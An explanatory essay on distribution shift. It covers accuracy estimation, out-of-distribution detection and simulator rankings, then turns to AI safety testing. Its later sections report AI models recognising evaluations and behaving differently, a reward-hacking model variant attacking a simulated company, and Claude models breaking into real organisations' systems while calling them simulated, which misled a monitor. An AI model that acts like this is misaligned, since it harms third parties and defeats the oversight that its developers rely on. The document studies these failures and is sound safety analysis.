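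### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) turns this into an estimate of accuracy:

1. Record the classifier's confidence on held-out images from A.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these images above it equals the classifier's accuracy at A.
3. Take the share of B's unlabelled images above the same threshold as the estimate of accuracy at B.

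In the earlier example, the classifier misread half of the portable images and 2% of the others, so its error was 2.96% at A and 30.8% at B. Therefore, 2.96% of A's images fall below the threshold. If these are half of the portable images and 2% of the others, 30.8% of B's images fall below it, and the estimate of 69.2% accuracy is correct. But if the classifier is as confident on portable images as on the others, 2.96% of each kind fall below the threshold, and the estimate for B is 97%, which is 28 points too high.

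The method does not need to separate right answers from wrong ones, because its two kinds of mistake can cancel:

true accuracy − estimate = P(right and below threshold) − P(wrong and above threshold)

Step 2 makes the two probabilities equal at A, but the estimate for B is correct only if they are also equal at B. A shortcut can easily make them unequal there by producing confident mistakes.

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, criticise ATC for also using one threshold for every class. In their bird-recognition data, mistakes persisted at higher confidence for one class than for the other, so a change in the mix of classes can bias the estimate. Their method learns from labelled source data how likely an answer is to be right, given the network's raw outputs. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, ATC's estimates were off by 1.3 percentage points on average, and one version of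 the new method did about as well. On Amazon reviews with a different mix of subgroups, ATC was off by 5.9 points and the new method by 1.0. ATC did better on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, with an error of 2.3 points compared with 4.2 for the new method.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If two classifiers give different answers for an image, at least one is wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of B's images, their error rates at B add up to at least 20%. This is true for any shift, but the total could be higher because the classifiers may also make the same mistakes.

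An actual estimate needs an assumption. Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that when the source and target accuracies of many networks lie on a straight line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks tend to lie on nearly the same line. Agreement requires no labels, so developers can find the line without them:

1. Train several networks on data from A.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on held-out images from A and on unlabelled images from B.
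3. Convert these rates to probits and fit a line.
4. Put a network's known accuracy at A into the formula for the line to estimate its accuracy at B.

### Why both methods need an assumption

Suppose one network has learned the rule "x" from the cat and dog photos and another has learned "x XOR y". Both are always right on held-out photos. On the target photos with yellow pixels, one has 100% accuracy and the other 0%, but we can't tell which is which from the unlabelled photos.

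If both networks are fully confident, ATC estimates 100% for each. The drop in their agreement rate from 100% to zero shows that there is a problem but does not identify the bad network. Any method using the same information would give the same two estimates whichever rule was correct, so for each network its estimate would be at least 50 points off in one of the two cases. Most people would pick the first network, but only because they already know that a corner pixel has nothing to do with cats.

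### What ODP-Bench found

How often the assumptions hold in practice has to be tested. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested ten methods on 29 target datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies. This correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

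| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| New ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Newer satellite images (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women who were ill (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

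Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods generally fail on natural shifts. That is a fair summary of all ten methods, but it understates how well these two did, since each was effective on 16 of the 25 datasets without artificial corruptions. Some of those successes were easy, however. On the new ImageNet test set, for example, ordinary held-out accuracy already predicts the ranking almost perfectly. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a method could overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 points and still score 1.

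The methods did worst when the target was a subgroup for which a shortcut fails, which is when developers most need a warning. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, most blond people are women. Models trained on it often classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, and no method was effective for blond men. When Yu and colleagues used single categories from PACS as subgroups, where there was no strong shortcut, the five methods they tried had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

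The CheXpert result has a similar explanation. Everyone in that target group was ill, so models that confidently called every patient healthy would agree with one another perfectly and have an accuracy of zero.

### Detecting unusual inputs

Even if B's managers knew the average accuracy, they might also want warnings about individual X-rays. Researchers have developed many detectors for this, most of which use a classifier's features or its confidence.

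A common feature-based detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. Let e(x) be the list of features that the network computes for image x, μ_c the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The detector computes

s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

and flags the image if s(x) is large. With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations between the image and the nearest class average. An image three standard deviations away scores 9. The simplest confidence-based detector just flags any image on which the classifier's confidence is low.

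Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither approach tests whether an image comes from a different distribution. The first tests whether the image's features are far from those seen in training, and the second tests whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC for telling dogs from the three trained classes was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

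Conversely, a classifier can have low confidence on an ordinary image. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, any of which could be the correct label. Confidence-based detectors could hardly distinguish these photos from photos of unfamiliar objects.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models with detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day, 10 of them of an unfamiliar kind, and its detector accepts 95% of the familiar X-rays and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. The detector would raise about 54 alarms a day, only four of them correct, and would miss the other six unfamiliar X-rays.

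Li and colleagues consider the problem fundamental. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do, and it still made mistakes. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That claim is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the images better. Their practical objection is more convincing. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on unusual images lost more than 10% of its accuracy on familiar objects that merely looked different. A hospital with a new scanner wants the new images classified correctly, so a detector that rejects them all would be of little help.

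Detecting that an image is unusual is also different from predicting that the classifier will get it wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured both abilities for 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The table gives average AUCs for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Unfamiliar images vs familiar ones the model got right | Unfamiliar images vs familiar ones it got wrong | Wrong vs right answers on familiar images |
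|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM (statistics from many layers) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

GRAM was good at finding unfamiliar images but no better than chance at finding mistakes. Low confidence was the best of the three at finding mistakes, so it often flagged misread familiar images as unfamiliar. All the unfamiliar images showed things outside the model's categories, so the experiment did not test the case that matters most to hospital B, which is mistakes on known diseases in images that look different.

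A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar images. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improved with held-out accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. Some modern training methods that raise accuracy also make the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Developers therefore have to test a detector with the model they plan to use.

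### Choosing between robot policies in simulation

Choosing the best of several models only requires ranking them correctly. A simulator could be useful for this even if it overestimates every policy's success, and Hickok's simulator ranked all five of his policies correctly.

A simple count of ranking mistakes treats them all alike, although confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm. The developers of SIMPLER, a simulator matched to real robot set-ups, introduced a measure that takes this into account, the mean maximum rank violation:

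MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wrong(i, j)

Here N is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and wrong(i, j) is 1 if the simulator ranks i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose a simulator ranks five policies correctly except for swapping two neighbours. If the swapped policies have real success rates of 50% and 20%, the MMRV is (0.3 + 0.3)/5 = 0.12, compared with 0.008 if their rates are 18% and 16%.

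SIMPLER's developers found that it could rank policies trained on real data. According to Hickok, however, a 2026 re-test compared three simulators with a total of 1,115 real attempts by five policies, and SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one. Another simulator, SimFoundry, had an MMRV of 0.018 (zero is a perfect ranking) for five types of policy in its developers' own tests. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on how carefully the developers copy the scene. In one study that Hickok cites, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90 with carefully built objects and scenes and 0.51 with an automatic reconstruction. A simulator that ranked policies correctly on one robot may therefore fail on another. Even Hickok's perfect ranking has a 95% interval that extends to an MMRV of 0.169.

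Some published correlations compare the simulated and real scores of a single model rather than the rankings of different policies. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks and gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. The company defines the correlation it cares about as one between scores of the same model. A high value means that tasks that are hard for the model in simulation also tend to be hard for it in reality. This is useful to know, but the simulator could still favour the wrong policy.

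For example, suppose that policy 1 succeeds in 90%, 60% and 30% of real attempts at three tasks, and policy 2 in 80%, 50% and 20%. In simulation, policy 1 succeeds in 85%, 55% and 25% of attempts, and policy 2 in 95%, 65% and 35%. For each policy, the simulated and real success rates are perfectly correlated across tasks. But policy 2 has the higher success rate on every task in simulation, even though it is worse at every task in reality.

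A ranking that is good overall can also be poor among the top models, the ones developers choose between. In one test by Yu and colleagues, ATC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy across all the image classifiers, but only 0.46 among the ten it rated highest. Eight of those ten were among the ten most accurate, so ATC was good for drawing up a shortlist but not for picking the best classifier. Developers can similarly use a simulator to choose the most promising policies and test only those on the real robot.

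### Testing on a small local sample

A random sample of labelled X-rays from B gives an estimate of the error there without any assumption about how B differs from A. Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did at A, and gives a margin of 19 percentage points with 50 images, 9.6 with 200, and 4.3 with 1,000. Even a small sample can detect a large rise in error. If the classifier gets about 31% of 50 images wrong, the interval runs from 12% to 50%, which rules out the 3% measured at A. Detecting a smaller change takes many more labels. By the standard approximation for a proportion, distinguishing an error of 3% from one of 5% takes roughly 1,500 images.

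The sample has to be random. If doctors send in the images they find interesting, the result will apply to those images and not to B's usual work. It also helps to record the type of machine and count the errors for each type separately. The labels should come from radiologists who have not seen the classifier's answers, because those answers might influence their own.

Comparing two classifiers takes fewer labels, because only the images on which they disagree affect which one is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 500 of 5,000 unlabelled images from B. A radiologist labels 100 of the 500, chosen at random, and the first classifier is right on 65. The margin for 100 images is 13.6 points, so the first classifier is probably right on more than half of the disagreements. Its accuracy at B is higher by about 10% × (65% − 35%), or 3 points. For the two networks trained on cats and dogs,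 a single labelled photo with a yellow pixel would be enough to choose between them.

### Gradual release and monitoring

A local test covers only the patients and machines that B has at the time, and a small one will miss rare failures. The hospital can limit the damage from failures the test missed by introducing the classifier in stages. It might first run the classifier without showing doctors its results, then use it in one ward, and later everywhere.

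The 3/n rule can help set the size of each stage. If 1,000 cases pass without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the next 1,000 cases would bring three failures on average, and the next 10,000 would bring 30. A hospital that wants to avoid 30 failures should expand in small steps. This calculation assumes later cases resemble the earlier ones, so a ward with different patients should start with its own small stage.

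After release, staff still need to check for changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends defining in advance the conditions in which a system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain. For a car built for European roads, a Chinese traffic sign is outside this domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the car may still misread the sign if few training images showed one. Monitoring therefore has to cover both the conditions and the model's performance within them. The paper also advises developers to plan how they will respond to an alert, including what the system should do immediately and how they will find and fix the cause.

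Hospital B could use a simple monitor, a weekly audit of 20 random X-rays. If the classifier's error is 3% and the hospital investigates whenever an audit finds three or more mistakes, it would have about one false alarm a year. If a new machine raised the error to 31%, the next audit would have a 97% chance of detecting the change. If the new machine took only one image in a hundred, the audit would include one of its images about every five weeks, so the hospital would do better to test that machine separately before using it.

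## What follows for tests of whether an AI system is safe?

Hospital B can test the classifier on its own X-rays without harming anyone, as long as doctors don't rely on its answers. Developers of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, have a harder problem. They may want to know whether an agent would misuse access to a bank's payment system, but giving it that access would risk the harm they want to prevent.

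Let P be the distribution of situations in training and testing, and Q the distribution in use. If an agent behaves well in 10,000 tests drawn from P, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it would misbehave in further tests from P. But Q also includes situations in which misbehaviour would do great damage, and P includes none of these, because nobody would knowingly stage one. The test results therefore set no limit on what the agent does in those situations, and any confidence about them has to come from an assumption about how its behaviour generalises.

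Developers test AI systems with imitations of real tools, such as a fake payment system. Such a test is a simulation of deployment, so it has its own reality gap. A language model may also detect that the payment system is fake and behave differently as a result.

### Sampling from deployment

In "Learning the prior", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes removing the difference between P and Q where possible. People answer a random sample of the questions that the model will receive in use, and the model trains on their answers. If the questions change, developers draw a new sample and continue training. This keeps P and Q the same, which secures good behaviour on average.

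In the discussion of the proposal, a critic replied that a good average is not enough. Suppose the model trains on 10,000 answers, then answers 100,000 more questions from the same pool, and gives a disastrous answer with probability 1 in 100,000. The chance that no such answer appears in training is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

and the chance of at least one disaster in use is about 63%. The model does not even need to be able to tell training from use. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 faultless answers would not rule out even a rate 30 times as high.

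Christiano accepted that failures too rare to appear in training need a separate remedy, such as adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. He argued that without samples from deployment, developers would not even get the right behaviour on average.

A failure can be as rare as the one in the critic's seemingly contrived model if only an unusual combination of circumstances triggers it. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, described below, occurred in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Sampling also works better for answers than for actions, because a hospital can hold back an answer until a radiologist has checked it, while a payment may go through before anyone reviews it.

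A model's record in public use is also evidence about Q. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record covers only ordinary use, and only incidents that somebody noticed. An early version of the same model broke into real systems during a test in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

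### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can remain competent in a new situation but pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues published the standard example in 2022. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand wall had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

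The robot arms that reached for the place where the salad dressing used to stand failed in a similar way. This kind of failure can do more damage than a loss of skill, because an agent that keeps its skills in a new level will get all the way to the wrong place instead of falling into the first pit, as a confused agent would.

Goal misgeneralization is also hard to detect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues let agents ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Sophisticated detectors of unusual inputs worked poorly, perhaps because a level with the coin in a new place looks much like any other. Agents did better with a simpler rule, which was to ask for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it.

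A September 2026 result concerns a variant of the language model Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic tested the variant in a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents had made in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The variant attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models never did. Unlike in CoinRun, training itself encouraged the bad behaviour, but the variant kept its technical competence and carried the habit of cheating into a much more serious situation.

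### When a model recognises a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

A model that can tell tests from real tasks resembles the second classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used to measure the distance between source and target. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The total variation distance between the distributions of tests and real tasks is then at least 0.75, so the model's rate of misbehaviour could differ by 75 percentage points between testing and use.

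Testing can underestimate or overestimate how often a model misbehaves in use. If this model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and never in the others, its rate of misbehavior is 2% in testing and 9.5% in use. If it instead misbehaves in half of the situations it classifies as tests and never in the others, the rate is 40% in testing and 2.5% in use.

Researchers studying deception have mostly worried about the first case. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported on training the models o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly against their instructions. Across a range of tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often included the possibility that they were being tested, and experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the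 improvement may therefore disappear when a model detects no sign of a test. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR also recommended investigating the problem more deeply.

### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

In the incidents at Anthropic, the danger came from models that treated the real world as a test. The company's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The tests asked the model to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional setting. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that normally block misuse were off.

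In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that their targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised this account on 9 September, and also reported the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6. It conceded that it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs to make such strong claims about what they actually believed. The table summarises the revised account.

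| Model | How its reasoning described the targets | What further experiments indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Clearer signs of reality barely changed its actions; only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it concluded late in the run that they were real and stopped | In reruns from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time |
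| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Signs that it lacked permission greatly reduced its attacks |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, never "simulated" | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Two of the four models described their targets as simulated. It is doubtful how far this explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Its training data presumably came mostly from earlier years, so a normal later date looked fake. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of the same evidence, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls the original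 run's reasoning biased. An analysis of the network's internal activity weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

Opus 4.7 responded more to signs that access was not permitted than to evidence that the company was real. In reruns, it engaged with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made no real difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit prohibition in the instructions lowered the rate to zero.

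The internal model's decision to stop had given Anthropic "cautious optimism" in July, because that model was the newest of the three. The reruns suggest the decision was mostly luck. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

A separate incident occurred in July during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that these actions caused no real-world harm.

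### Replaying the incidents in simulation

Anthropic then built simulated versions of its incidents to compare models. Its September assessment reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor provoked the models, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors.

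In these replays, the models were right that the systems were simulated. The results therefore cannot show whether a newer model would also have stopped at a real company's system, or would have attacked it after wrongly deciding that it was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

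Dismissing harmful actions in a simulation would still be a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, also replayed AISI's test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for regarding its targets as simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

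One possible cause is that much of training takes place in simulated environments. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 training environments are simulated, and a model has learned this frequency. Evidence that is 100 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation would still leave the odds at about 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Using the training frequency outside training is the same error as applying hospital A's rate of pneumonia at hospital B. Anthropic suggests that its models may have such a bias. It found that Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts in this way in about 0.025% of training episodes. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, and the company could not identify a root cause.

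The tests before release had not revealed the problem, and none of them combined mixed signals about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised in environments that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic chose it, which the company now considers a mistake. This looks like a case of underspecification, since the tests barely distinguished the two versions.

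Reviewing a model's behaviour afterwards only helps if the reviewer recognises the failure. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. The model's reasoning claimed that everything was simulated, and this misled the monitor too. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Does good behaviour generalise?

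One serious argument for optimism concerns models that imitate people. Cohen points out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone. A model that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one, but an advanced imitation learner would probably imitate people well.

One objection is that "achieve X" may be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a model might learn the first and pursue X by extreme means. Cohen answers that the model has to fit all its data, and that a rule that imitates people in most situations but pursues X without limit in a few is more complicated than one that always imitates them. His answer relies on the same preference for simple rules that favours "green" over "grue". He adds that no person has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world,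 so the data contain no example of it.

Cohen's argument is persuasive about accurate imitators, but a model may be accurate only in situations like those in its training data, and a policy trained on demonstrations can drift into states that no demonstrator visited. Its errors there need not resemble a takeover, since a random mistake is rarely a workable plan, but this is less reassuring than Cohen's argument. The argument also does not cover most current agents, because developers train them first to imitate text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Cohen treats reinforcement learners as a different case.

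Some of the best evidence that good behaviour spreads in agents trained this way comes from the investigation of the incidents. Anthropic took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more environments that teach appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, its average score for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning before the incidents, yet its newest models averaged below 2, so training changes made for other reasons had apparently reduced it. Both results depend on simulated tests graded by a model.

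Some alignment researchers doubt that good aims will carry over as reliably as competence does. If training leaves a model with a bad habit in arithmetic, its bridge design will fail a check, and the model can trace the error. A slightly wrong aim produces no such signal. The model can examine its aims, but it will judge them by the aims it already has.

Opus 4.7's answers only partly fit this worry. When researchers asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted permission, and whether this covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had none. The questions were leading, but the model could evidently apply the right rule once prompted. In reruns without such questions, it raised the issue of permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.
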